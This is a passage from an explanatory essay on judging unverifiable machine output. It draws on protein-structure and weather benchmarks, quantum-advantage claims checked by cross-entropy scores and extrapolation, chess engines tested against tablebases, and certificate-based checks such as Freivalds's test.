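Older approaches, which rely more on what researchers know about RNA, have stayed competitive longest in RNA structure prediction. CASP's organizers say that deep learning was usually no better than these approaches in CASP16. The top-ranked method, Vfold, scored 0.51 on single chains, slightly ahead of AlphaFold3's 0.46. Expert guidance may account for some of the difference, but Vfold is also a different method, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. The same problem affects every comparison between experts and servers, because experts also have more time and can consult the servers' predictions. CASP can show that people still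 add something to the machines, but the contribution of their judgement is hard to separate from these other advantages.

General-purpose AI models have recently begun to attempt structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they could not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the company's latest models match specialized programs on most of the protein tasks tested, but names predicting complete structures as a clear weakness. The best predictor of a protein's structure is therefore still a narrow system.

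### When the experiment may be wrong

The experimental structure used as an answer key can differ from the protein's actual structure, because crystallographers have to infer where the atoms are. They pass X-rays through a crystal, use the resulting pattern to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and then fit a chain of amino acids into the map. Where the map is blurred, they have to decide what to put there.

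Yuan and colleagues found that predictions in CASP16 agreed less well with experimental structures that had poor geometry, such as improbable angles between atoms. These proteins may have been hard for experimenters and predictors alike. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that experimental errors may cause some of the disagreement, and that predictions could help find those errors. They think one flexible protein may switch between its measured shape and the predicted one, so the predicted shape may also be real.

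This problem grows as the programs improve. A small experimental error hardly affects the result when a model is 10 ångströms away from the experiment, but it may be most of the difference when the model is half an ångström away. At that point, a higher score may mean only that a program has reproduced the crystallographers' habits more closely.

Comparing the prediction with the map avoids some of this. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues did so in 2024 for AlphaFold predictions, using maps they had calculated without relying on the published structures. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well, but others differed from them even in parts where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. Some were distorted over long distances or had domains at the wrong angle, and others had local errors in the chain or its side groups. Two experimental structures of the same protein in different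 crystals also differ, but typically by less than a prediction differs from an experimental structure. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that biologists should treat the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirm important details by experiment.

### Confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is a prediction of the amino acid's score on lDDT, a measure of whether the distances between neighbouring atoms are right. Because lDDT covers only short distances, an amino acid can have a high pLDDT even when its whole domain is in the wrong place. AlphaFold therefore also gives each pair of amino acids a predicted aligned error, which estimates how far off one would be if the other were correctly placed. Biologists need this second estimate to judge whether two domains are at the right angle.

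A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right or, in this case, how accurate it is. To test this, evaluators wait for the experimental structures, group amino acids with similar confidence scores, and calculate each group's average true lDDT. If a thousand amino acids have a pLDDT of about 90 and their true lDDT averages 89, the program is well calibrated at that level. If it averages 70, the program is overconfident. To be useful, the scores also have to separate the good parts of a model from the bad ones, since a program could give every amino acid the same score and still be right on average.

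CASP's organizers say that groups' estimates of their own accuracy have been consistently reliable, and they no longer ask third parties to estimate the accuracy of single-protein models. Yet Yuan and colleagues call the ranking of models a persistent weakness of most groups. Both can be true because an estimate that is usually within five points can distinguish a model with a true score of 90 from one with a true score of 50, but it cannot reliably rank five models whose true scores are between 84 and 88.

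For the 18 CASP16 complexes mentioned above, choosing among AlphaFold3's predictions by confidence was only slightly better than choosing at random. AlphaFold3 made 25 attempts at each complex, and the attempts with the highest confidence had an average DockQ of 0.51, against 0.48 for all attempts. The coding agents in Zheng's benchmark did worse, and chose among their own attempts barely better than chance.

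Average scores can also hide how often a program returns no prediction. CAMEO, an automated weekly test, reports averages both with and without missing predictions. In one week, an entry that used AlphaFold's public database returned models for 7 of 10 targets. Its average lDDT was 87.0 over those seven and 60.9 over all ten, with missing models counted as zero. Both averages are correct, but someone with a new protein also needs to know whether the program is likely to return a model for it.

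### Memorized examples

A blind test ensures that a program has not had access to the answer, but it may have had access to a very similar one. Proteins in the same family often have nearly the same shape, and the Protein Data Bank contains structures from many families. A program could do well on a new protein by reusing the known structure of a related one.

For single proteins, the evidence suggests that AlphaFold does more than that. Yuan and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and whether the Data Bank contained a detectable relative of the target. Accuracy did depend on how many related *sequences* were available, but the method is designed to use those as input. AlphaFold can also predict a small fraction of natural proteins without any related sequences, so it seems to have learned some general rules of folding.

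The evidence is less favourable for ligands, small molecules such as drugs that attach to proteins. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold3 and its competitors on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of protein-ligand complexes that became public after the programs' training data ended. They measured how similar each complex was to its closest match in those data. The programs were accurate on complexes that resembled a training example, but their accuracy fell steeply as the resemblance decreased. Most of their success therefore seems to depend on training examples with a similar ligand in a similar place. Experiments that alter the binding site, where the ligand attaches, support this.

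If a test set contains many complexes similar to those in a program's training data, the average score will overstate how well the program will predict new kinds of drugs, which is what pharmaceutical companies want it for. Reporting accuracy separately for each level of similarity is more informative. *PRETZEL* reports errors below 2 ångströms for 16 of the 17 peptide complexes in its check, but all 17 structures were public before HighFold3's training data ended, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

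Evaluators also need more structures that are unlike the old ones. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes a release of 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached, intended for testing co-folding programs. The structures can serve as a blind test only for programs trained before the release.

### How reality scores a weather forecast

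Nobody has to organize a blind test for weather forecasts, because each forecast is made before the outcome is known and anyone can score it afterward. People can make some forecasts by looking at the sky, but no one can calculate the state of the whole atmosphere ten days ahead without a computer.

Traditional forecasting models divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. They start from the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell, use the laws of physics to calculate how these change over a few minutes, and repeat the calculation until they reach the forecast date. AI models learn from records of past weather instead. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. It then continues in six-hour steps, using each prediction as input for the next.

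Evaluators usually measure forecast error by the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across all places. They calculate it separately for each quantity, altitude and number of days ahead. GraphCast had smaller errors on most of these combinations than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model, which is widely regarded as the best physics-based one. The Centre has since begun running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one.

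A small average error can be misleading. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and will bring winds of 40 metres per second to the one it hits and leave the other calm. A forecaster who names one town has no error half the time and an error of 40 in both towns the other half, so the mean squared error is 800. A forecaster who predicts 20 metres per second for both towns is always off by 20 in each, so the mean squared error is 400. The second forecast scores better, even though it describes weather that will not happen and warns neither town of a severe storm.

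Models that learn by minimizing squared error therefore tend to produce forecasts that are too smooth, especially several days ahead. One remedy is to have a model produce many different forecasts and to score the probabilities they imply. In the example, half the forecasts should show the storm in one town and half in the other. DeepMind's later model GenCast works this way.

The data used to score weather forecasts are also less independent than they look. Most of the atmosphere has no instruments in it, so forecasting centres estimate conditions everywhere by combining the available observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. Evaluators usually score forecasts against such an estimate. GraphCast also learned from estimates of this kind, so it may have picked up some of their errors, and evaluators would not count these as mistakes. Comparing forecasts directly with measurements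 from weather stations and balloons avoids the problem, but only where such measurements exist.

### Storms and records outside the training data

The most important forecasts are often for events more extreme than any in the training data. Such events are rare, so they hardly affect an average score. A model could have the best average score in the world and still forecast these events badly.

In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. They removed the strong tropical cyclones from the training data of Nvidia's FourCastNet, retrained it, and used it to forecast some of the strongest cyclones on record. It consistently predicted weaker storms. The ordinary version, which was trained on data that included strong cyclones, did better. So the retrained version had not learned from weak storms how a very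 strong one develops.

They also trained a version that had seen strong cyclones in some oceans but not in one other, and it could forecast strong cyclones there fairly well. An out-of-distribution case can therefore be unfamiliar in a way that matters little, such as its location, or a great deal, such as its strength, and nobody could have told which was which from the model's average score.

The experiment shows what one model does when researchers hide data from it. In a study from the same year, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading AI models with the European Centre's physics-based model on real heat, cold and wind events more extreme than any in the AI models' training data for the same place and season. The physics-based model was more accurate on these events, even though the AI models often did better on ordinary weather. The AI models tended to underestimate how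 extreme the events were, and their errors were larger when an event exceeded the previous record by more.

A plausible explanation is that the equations in a physics-based model apply to a heatwave of any intensity, while an AI model has no such equations unless its developers build them in. The physics-based model also uses approximations for clouds and other small-scale processes, which researchers have tuned to past weather. The AI model may have learned something equivalent to the equations, but only tests outside its training range can establish that.

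Testing models only on days when a record was set would unfairly favor a model that predicted records every day. Evaluators also have to count the days when a model predicted a record and none occurred.

### Cases that nobody measures

Most predicted protein structures will never be tested experimentally. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that researchers have added almost two million predicted complexes to AlphaFold's public database. They sensibly kept only high-confidence predictions, but evaluators can check those confidence scores only on complexes that laboratories have measured.

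If the measured cases were a random sample of all cases, statistics would support an inference to the rest, but the samples would still be small. The main phase of CASP16's single-protein category had 42 targets, and for each one at least one group submitted a model with the correct fold. If the field's true failure rate were 7%, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 42 random targets without a miss (0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05). A perfect record on 42 targets is therefore compatible with tens of thousands of failures among a million proteins. This calculation also counts only the best model submitted for each target, and a biologist with an unmeasured protein has no sure way to identify the best one.

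CASP's targets are not a random sample, either, because they include only proteins that some laboratory considered worth studying and managed to measure. Many proteins have long flexible parts with no fixed shape, which experiments often cannot resolve, and others are hard to produce in sufficient quantity. The organizers now ask specifically for viral proteins, proteins embedded in cell membranes and very large proteins, which makes the sample more varied, but they still depend on what laboratories can deliver.

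Weather forecasts have fewer gaps of this kind, because instruments measure the weather across much of the world every day. But those measurements all come from the present climate. If an AI model has forecast thousands of ordinary days correctly, its record is a good reason to trust it on ordinary days, but a much weaker reason to trust its forecast of a heatwave five degrees hotter than any before it. People would also have to decide whether to act on that forecast before they could check it against the actual weather.

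## Extrapolating from solvable cases: quantum processors and chess endgames

Some machines do work that no laboratory measurement can confirm. Evaluators can test such a machine on easier cases, where they can calculate the right answer, and use the results to estimate how well it does on harder ones. Google's researchers used this approach in 2019, when they claimed that a quantum processor had done something that no ordinary computer could. Evaluators can do something similar in chess, because computers have solved the game for positions with few pieces.

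### Random circuit sampling

Physicists usually say that a quantum processor has an advantage if it performs a task that no classical (ordinary) computer could perform in a practical amount of time. Older papers call this "supremacy". The best-known claims of advantage concern random circuit sampling. Researchers pick a quantum circuit at random, and the processor has to produce each string of 0s and 1s with the probability that quantum theory gives for that circuit. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) defends these claims but describes the task as nearly useless. Researchers chose it because small, error-prone processors can attempt it and classical computers need enormous resources for it.

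The strings are not all equally likely. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019), which accompanied Google's claim, compares their probabilities to the bright and dark speckles in laser light. Errors make the probabilities more equal, so a faulty processor produces the likely strings less often than an error-free one would.

Researchers usually score the strings by linear cross-entropy benchmarking, or XEB:

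F = 2ⁿ × (mean ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

Here *n* is the number of qubits, and a string's ideal probability is the probability that an error-free processor would output it. Researchers have to calculate these probabilities on a classical computer.

Suppose that a two-qubit circuit should give the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A machine that ignores the circuit and guesses uniformly gives each string a quarter of the time. The mean ideal probability of its outputs is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.25, so

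F = 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0

A perfect sampler gives 00 half the time, 01 three tenths of the time, and so on. The mean is then 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, so

F = 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46

The score measures only how likely the outputs are, so a machine that always gives 00 would score 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, more than twice the perfect sampler's score, though its sample would be badly wrong.

On a large random circuit, a perfect sampler scores close to 1. Let *x* be a string's ideal probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, so that the average *x* over all strings is 1. If the circuit has enough qubits and operations, the values of *x* follow an exponential distribution, with density e^(−x). A uniform guesser picks all strings equally often, so its average *x* is 1 and its score is 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect sampler picks each string with probability proportional to *x*, so its average *x* is the mean of *x*² over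 all strings, which is 2, and its score is 2 − 1 = 1. About 74% of the perfect sampler's strings have above-average probability, compared with 37% of the guesser's.

Real processors score far lower. Hangleiter gives typical values of about 0.1% for superconducting processors and about 10% for processors that use trapped ions (charged atoms). A score of 0.1% is roughly what would result if one string in a thousand came from a perfect sampler and the rest were chosen uniformly at random. Distinguishing a score F from zero takes about 1/F² samples, or about a million for a score of 0.1%.

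### Why nobody could calculate the score directly

In *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* (2019), Arute, Arya and colleagues reported that Google's Sycamore processor had sampled a 53-qubit circuit a million times in about 200 seconds. They estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task. To support their claim of quantum supremacy, they had to show both that the processor's sample was good enough and that classical computers could not match it.

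Scoring the sample required the ideal probabilities, but the claim of an advantage depended on those probabilities being too hard to calculate. The straightforward method stores one amplitude for every possible string. At 8 bytes per amplitude, 37 qubits take about 1.1 terabytes, and Google's team simulated circuits of that size on a single server with 1.5 terabytes of memory. The team used a German supercomputer to simulate some circuits with up to 43 qubits. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, so 53 qubits would take about 72 petabytes.

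Checking a sample requires accurate ideal probabilities however poor the sample is, so a low score doesn't reduce the computation needed. Imitating a low-scoring sample is easier, because a classical program that only has to match a score of 0.1% can take shortcuts. Hangleiter concludes that noisy experiments will most likely always be easier to imitate than to verify with this score.

### Smaller and simplified circuits

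*Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) had already proposed a workaround. Researchers would measure the score on circuits they could simulate, extrapolate it to larger circuits, and compare the result with a theoretical estimate of the errors. Google's team did this in several ways.

The team ran complete circuits on 12 to 38 qubits, for which it could calculate the true score. It also ran "patch circuits", which leave out all the two-qubit operations along a line across the chip. The two halves then cannot affect each other, so a computer can score each half separately and multiply the results. For 53 qubits, the larger half has 27, so the computer has to track about 134 million amplitudes at a time instead of 9 million billion. In "elided circuits", the team left out only some of the early operations along the line. The halves still affect each other, so these circuits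 are more like the complete ones but take more computation to simulate than patch circuits.

On circuits small enough to check in full, the simplified versions gave almost the same scores. Patch circuits typically scored within 5% of complete ones, and the largest difference was 10%. Elided circuits scored on average 1.01 times as high as complete ones, with a standard deviation of 5%.

The team also predicted scores from the error rates of individual operations. If errors are independent, the chance that a whole circuit runs correctly is the product of the chances for each of its parts. Hangleiter gives error rates of about 0.6% for Sycamore's two-qubit operations and 4% for measuring a qubit. In a 53-qubit circuit with 400 two-qubit operations, for example, the two-qubit operations would all work with probability 0.994⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09, and the measurements with probability 0.96⁵³ ≈ 0.11. The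 product is about 1%, and errors in the one-qubit operations would lower it further. For patch circuits with about a thousand operations, such predictions were within 10 to 20% of the measured scores.

Applying these results to the 53-qubit circuits assumes that nothing new goes wrong once a circuit becomes too complex to simulate. John Martinis, who had led the hardware work, presented this assumption as a finding of the experiment at Hot Chips, a computer-chip conference, in 2020. The tests do support it. However, the team had expected patch circuits, which contain fewer operations, to score about 10% higher than complete circuits, and they did not. The team attributed this to having tuned the operations for complete circuits. That is plausible, but it would mean the close agreement came partly from two effects that cancelled out.

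### What later calculations confirmed

IBM disputed the estimate of 10,000 years as soon as it appeared. Its researchers argued that a supercomputer could finish in a few days if it stored the whole quantum state using its disks as well as its memory, but they did not run the calculation. According to Hangleiter, others matched Google's samples on classical computers two years later, partly by exploiting the low score, and doing so now takes only minutes.

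So Google had greatly overestimated how long classical computers would need, but its estimate of the processor's quality was right. Better simulation methods eventually let researchers calculate the true score of the 2019 samples, which agreed with the extrapolated value within the error bars. Google's team had based the quality estimate on a pattern it had measured in several ways on one machine. Its time estimate was wrong because the team had in effect predicted the best program anyone would write, and people kept writing better programs.

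Newer experiments have more qubits and fewer errors. Google has reached 70 qubits, the University of Science and Technology of China 83, and the company Quantinuum 98. As far as Hangleiter knows, Google's first random circuit sampling experiment is the only one that anyone has matched with a classical computer, though a Chinese one from 2021 seems to be within reach. The confirmed 2019 estimate is a good reason to trust the same methods for these experiments, but it is only one success, and that experiment turned out to be only slightly too large to check at the time.

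Quantinuum also tested its processors in a way that needs no classical simulation. It ran a circuit forwards and then in reverse, and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state. Without errors, they would always do so. However, the test misses any error that the reverse run undoes.

### High scores without faithful sampling

Even the true score is a proxy for the fidelity, which physicists want to know but cannot calculate. Fidelity measures how close the processor's quantum state is to the ideal state just before the measurement, and it equals 1 when the two are identical. Physicists can calculate the score, at least in principle, so they use it to estimate the fidelity. Google estimated the score itself from simplified circuits, which is why Hangleiter calls the evidence a proxy of a proxy.

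Xun Gao and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (2021) that the score can be high even when the fidelity is low. Their classical algorithm adds strong noise at carefully chosen places, which breaks the circuit into pieces that are easy to simulate, and it simulates those instead of the whole circuit. The resulting samples correspond to a state with a tiny fidelity, but they contain enough of the likely strings to score highly.

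Hangleiter explains when this can happen. If ε is the error rate per qubit in each layer of operations and *d* is the number of layers, the fidelity falls as e^(−εnd). As long as εn is below a threshold that depends on the circuit's design, the score falls at the same rate and is a good proxy for the fidelity. Above the threshold, the score falls only as e^(−κd), where κ is a constant, and it can remain high even when the fidelity is very low. Google's team checked that its later experiment was well below the threshold. The 2019 experiment turned out to be right at the boundary.

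For circuits like Google's, Hangleiter puts κ at 0.4 to 0.5 for the best cheating algorithms and εn at 0.2 to 0.4 for the processors. At the midpoints of these ranges, with 20 layers, an algorithm would score about e^(−9), or 0.0001, and a processor about e^(−6), or 0.0025. The processor scores higher, but a better algorithm could match it, and Hangleiter considers it an open question whether one exists.

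Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (2022) that a classical algorithm can imitate a noisy processor, errors included, so closely that no statistical test could distinguish the two sets of samples. The algorithm's running time grows as a fixed power of the number of qubits and samples, whereas that of straightforward simulation grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the ideal probabilities are spread over many strings and that the error rate per operation stays the same as circuits grow. In *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (2024), Schuster, Yin and colleagues extended such results well beyond random circuits, to estimating averages that a noisy processor could measure for most starting states.

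These proofs limit what noisy processors can achieve as they get larger. A particular experiment may still be impractical to imitate, because even a running time that grows slowly can be far too long. Hangleiter also thinks that a constant error rate is the wrong assumption for now, since engineers have reduced error rates while adding qubits. He expects error correction to continue the trend.

### Claims that should be easier to check

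In October 2025 Google announced its Quantum Echoes experiment. The processor runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures the effect of the disturbance as a number averaged over many runs. Google called the experiment verifiable because another quantum processor can repeat it and should get the same number, whereas two correct samples of a random circuit's output contain different strings. This makes comparison easier, but two processors with similar faults could produce the same wrong number.

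In another experiment in 2025, a team that included Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase used a trapped-ion processor to generate random numbers for a customer who does not trust the processor's owner. The customer sends new random circuits and requires the samples within seconds. Afterwards, the customer picks some of the circuits at random and uses supercomputers to score their samples. No known classical method could have produced such high-scoring samples in the time allowed, so they must have come from quantum measurements, whose results nobody can predict.

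This certified randomness requires circuits that nobody can simulate in seconds but that a supercomputer can check later. Faster classical methods make both simulating and checking easier, so the customer has to keep changing the circuits. Cryptographic methods such as Urmila Mahadev's protocol would not need the supercomputer, but they require much larger quantum processors. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts classically certifiable random numbers from machines that can perform between a million and a billion operations. Recent random circuit experiments have used a few thousand operations.

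D-Wave claimed in 2025 that one of its annealers, a specialized type of quantum machine, had run a physics simulation that classical computers could not. It simulated spin glasses, which are disordered systems of interacting particles. Joseph Tindall of the Flatiron Institute and his colleagues worked on the same problem with classical computers, using tensor networks, which compress the description of a quantum state. They did some of the calculations on a laptop, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists solve difficult quantum problem using ordinary computers*. D-Wave objected that they had covered only part of its experiment. Gazeta.ru's *Обычный ноутбук впервые смог «догнать» квантовый компьютер* (2026) reports that *Science* has published their work and that their results agree with the quantum machine's data. As with Google in 2019, the classical work undermined the claim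 of an advantage but supported the machine's accuracy.

In July 2026 IBM and several partners claimed quantum advantage in three papers. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* argues that extrapolating from smaller or simpler circuits does not fully validate the hard ones, because noise may behave differently there. For one of the papers, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago started with a circuit made of Clifford operations, which classical computers can simulate efficiently. They then inserted T gates, which make the simulation hard. They used extra qubits to detect errors during each run and discarded the runs with detected errors. They calculated a minimum fidelity for the hard circuit from the known fidelity of the easy one and the information about errors.

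This method still starts from a solvable case, but it also gathers evidence while running the computation that nobody can simulate. It is convincing to the extent that the checks would detect any errors the T gates add. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM has invited others to prove it wrong. The public Quantum Advantage Tracker website compares such claims with the best classical methods.

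Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has achieved a quantum advantage. Hangleiter asked colleagues informally, and fewer than half thought so. He believes they are too sceptical, partly because many stopped following the subject after the classical simulation of Google's first experiment. He compares the current evidence with the tests of Bell's inequalities in the 1980s, which supported quantum mechanics against a class of more intuitive theories but left loopholes that physicists closed only later.

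*The NISQ Trap* (2026) (NISQ stands for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum") is much more critical. It counts more than forty announcements of this general kind since 2018, from American companies and Chinese groups, and describes how classical results repeatedly caught up with such claims. Hangleiter would accept some of this, since he says that classical programs have matched all but one of the experiments on boson sampling, a related task for machines that use light. He bases his argument on random circuit sampling, where the newer experiments remain unmatched.

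### Testing chess engines against perfect play

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programs build tablebases backwards from checkmate. A position is lost if the player to move is checkmated or if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. It is won if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses. The program applies these rules until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that the website Lichess offers them for free.

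Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then explores the likely continuations. They tested it on three- and four-piece positions in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so winning more slowly than necessary did not count.

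Together, the six four-piece endings in the study contain about 20.6 million such positions. The overall error rates were as follows, with each network's Elo rating in brackets.

| Network | Without search | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training (1717) | 10% | 0.83% |
| Best available in May 2021 (3062) | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With the better network and search, the program made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endings. Of the 714 mistakes, 423 came in endings with a king and a pawn on each side.

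The network was less reliable on uncommon kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. Without search, the better network made mistakes in 2% of these draws, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. A longer search usually corrected such mistakes, but in one position the program needed about 12,000 simulations before it stopped choosing a king move that only draws.

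These figures are for a program from 2021. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested later versions of both engines on endings with three to five pieces, mostly without search. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. These rates are a poor measure of how well Stockfish normally plays, because the researchers had limited it to a rating of 2850 and its small network is meant to evaluate positions during a deep search, not to choose moves alone. When they repeated the test with a search on four sets of positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes. There seem to be no similar tests of the newest engines.

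Engines can also consult tablebases during a game. An engine that does so plays perfectly in the endings they cover, but its perfect score there is not evidence of how well it plays other positions.

Go has no comparable tablebases, because the board fills up during play. But some Go endgames consist of independent regions, and a program can solve each one and combine the results. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, set the strongest free Go program, KataGo, against an exact solver in 120 such positions, all of which White can win by half a point. Playing White, the solver won all 120, while KataGo, with a short search, won 109. In one position KataGo missed the only winning move even with a search of 200,000 nodes, and it estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34% although perfect play would have won. The positions came from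 puzzles chosen for their mathematical structure, so KataGo may well do better in ordinary endgames.

### When the solvable cases are a fair sample

Extrapolation is safest when the feature that makes a case solvable has no effect on how well the machine handles it.

For quantum circuits, that feature is how easily a classical computer can simulate them. There is no obvious reason for a chip's operations to fail more often when a supercomputer cannot simulate the circuit. Google's team could also make a large circuit much easier to simulate by removing a few operations, which left the processor's work almost unchanged. It helps that random circuits resemble one another. *What Have Google's Random Quantum Circuit Simulation Experiments Demonstrated about Quantum Supremacy?* (2020) points out that they have no structure apart from the number of qubits and the operations on them. Circuits for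 chemistry do have structure, so a good score on random circuits is weaker evidence of how well a processor would run them.

In chess, the solvable positions are the ones with few pieces. The number of pieces changes what a player has to do, and adding even one can greatly increase the error rate. Without search, the better network that Haque, Wei and Müller tested made 5 mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions. At that rate, it would have made about 1,900 mistakes in the four-piece positions, but it made 47,581, about 25 times as many.

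A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, so the step from tablebases to the whole game is far larger. It isn't clear whether the error rate would rise or fall. Positions with more pieces are more complicated, but the network has probably had more practice with those that occur in normal games, and they often have several good moves. The tests also include many legal positions that no sensible game would reach. These tests prove that engines far stronger than any person still make mistakes, but they don't give an error rate for a whole game.

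Before extrapolating to cases they can't solve, evaluators can test the method on cases they can. They use only the easiest cases to predict the results for somewhat harder ones, then compare the predictions with the known answers. Google's simplified circuits passed such a test on up to 38 qubits, but three-piece chess endings would have failed it. Evaluators have good reason not to extrapolate further if the predictions are wrong, though accurate predictions don't guarantee that the next extrapolation will work.

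Extrapolation also depends on whether someone is trying to cheat. Hangleiter contrasts physicists, who assume that nature is not trying to fool them, with cryptographers, who worry that a supplier might sell a fake quantum computer. A dishonest supplier could run the small circuits properly and invent the results for the large ones. The customer in the certified randomness experiment guards against this by choosing which circuits to check only after receiving the samples. But this works only if the customer could check any of the circuits, and nobody can check the largest ones.

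## Answers that can be checked without being reproduced

Extrapolation is unnecessary when people can check a machine's answer to a hard question directly, which sometimes takes far less work than finding the answer. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn takes 24 divisions, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

Factoring a number takes more work than checking its factors, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

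A certificate is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than finding it. For example, 8,633 is not prime, and its factors 89 and 97 are a certificate of that.

Finding an answer is usually harder than checking one because it means searching through many candidates instead of examining one. Most computer scientists believe that for many problems no method can close this gap, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a precise version of that belief for one family of logic puzzles. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of the hypothesis in October 2026 and released it for experts to study. If the disproof is right, solutions to those puzzles are easier to find than researchers had assumed.

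### Freivalds's test

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, because the product has *n*² entries and each is a sum of *n* products. For *n* = 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product C without repeating the calculation.

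1. Toss a coin *n* times to get a column *r* of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(B*r*).
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Compare the two columns. If they differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat with new coin tosses.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a machine gives the second row as (43, 51). Two of the four possible columns *r* expose the mistake.

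| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Differ |

If C is not the product AB, at least half of the possible columns *r* will expose the error. The difference AB − C must have a non-zero entry somewhere, say in column *j*. When the checker multiplies that entry's row by *r*, the *j*th coin toss decides whether the entry is added to the sum. Whatever the other tosses were, the sum cannot be zero for both results of the *j*th toss, so at least one of them reveals the error.

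A wrong matrix product passes one round of checking with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Each round takes about 3*n*² steps for *n* × *n* matrices. For *n* = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, roughly 170 times fewer than the multiplication itself.

The guarantee comes from the coin tosses and requires no assumptions about the machine. It holds even if the machine is trying to cheat, provided that it has to commit itself to C before the tosses. (A machine that knew *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything it liked in the second column.)

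A pass certifies one product but is not evidence that the machine multiplies matrices well in general, and its next product may be wrong. This hardly matters to users who check every answer, since they can rely on the products that pass even if the machine often fails. Users who check only a sample have to infer the quality of the unchecked answers statistically, and so have to ask whether the sample is representative.

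The test also does not give the probability that a passing product is wrong, because that depends partly on how often the machine makes mistakes. If only one product in a million were right, about one wrong product in each million would also pass, so about half of the passing products would be wrong.

### Verifying a quantum computer with an ordinary one

Some quantum computations give answers that are easy to check. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a quantum computer factor large numbers, and anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but the algorithm needs much larger processors than anyone has built. The results of simulating a molecule can't be checked so easily, and cross-entropy scoring works only for circuits that a classical computer can simulate. But in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018), Urmila Mahadev proved that an ordinary computer can exchange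 messages with a quantum computer to check its answer to any yes-or-no question that the quantum computer can solve efficiently.

Her protocol builds on the earlier discovery that a processor can encode every step of a computation in a single quantum state. A checker can find out whether the steps are valid and lead to the claimed answer by measuring a few randomly chosen qubits of this state and repeating the process enough times. The checker needs two kinds of measurement. The first gives 0 or 1 with the usual probabilities, and the second depends on how the amplitudes of 0 and 1 combine.

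An ordinary computer cannot measure qubits, so it has to rely on the quantum processor it is checking to measure them. A processor programmed to cheat could fabricate a suitable result after receiving the choice of measurement. Mahadev's protocol prevents this by making the processor commit to a quantum state first.

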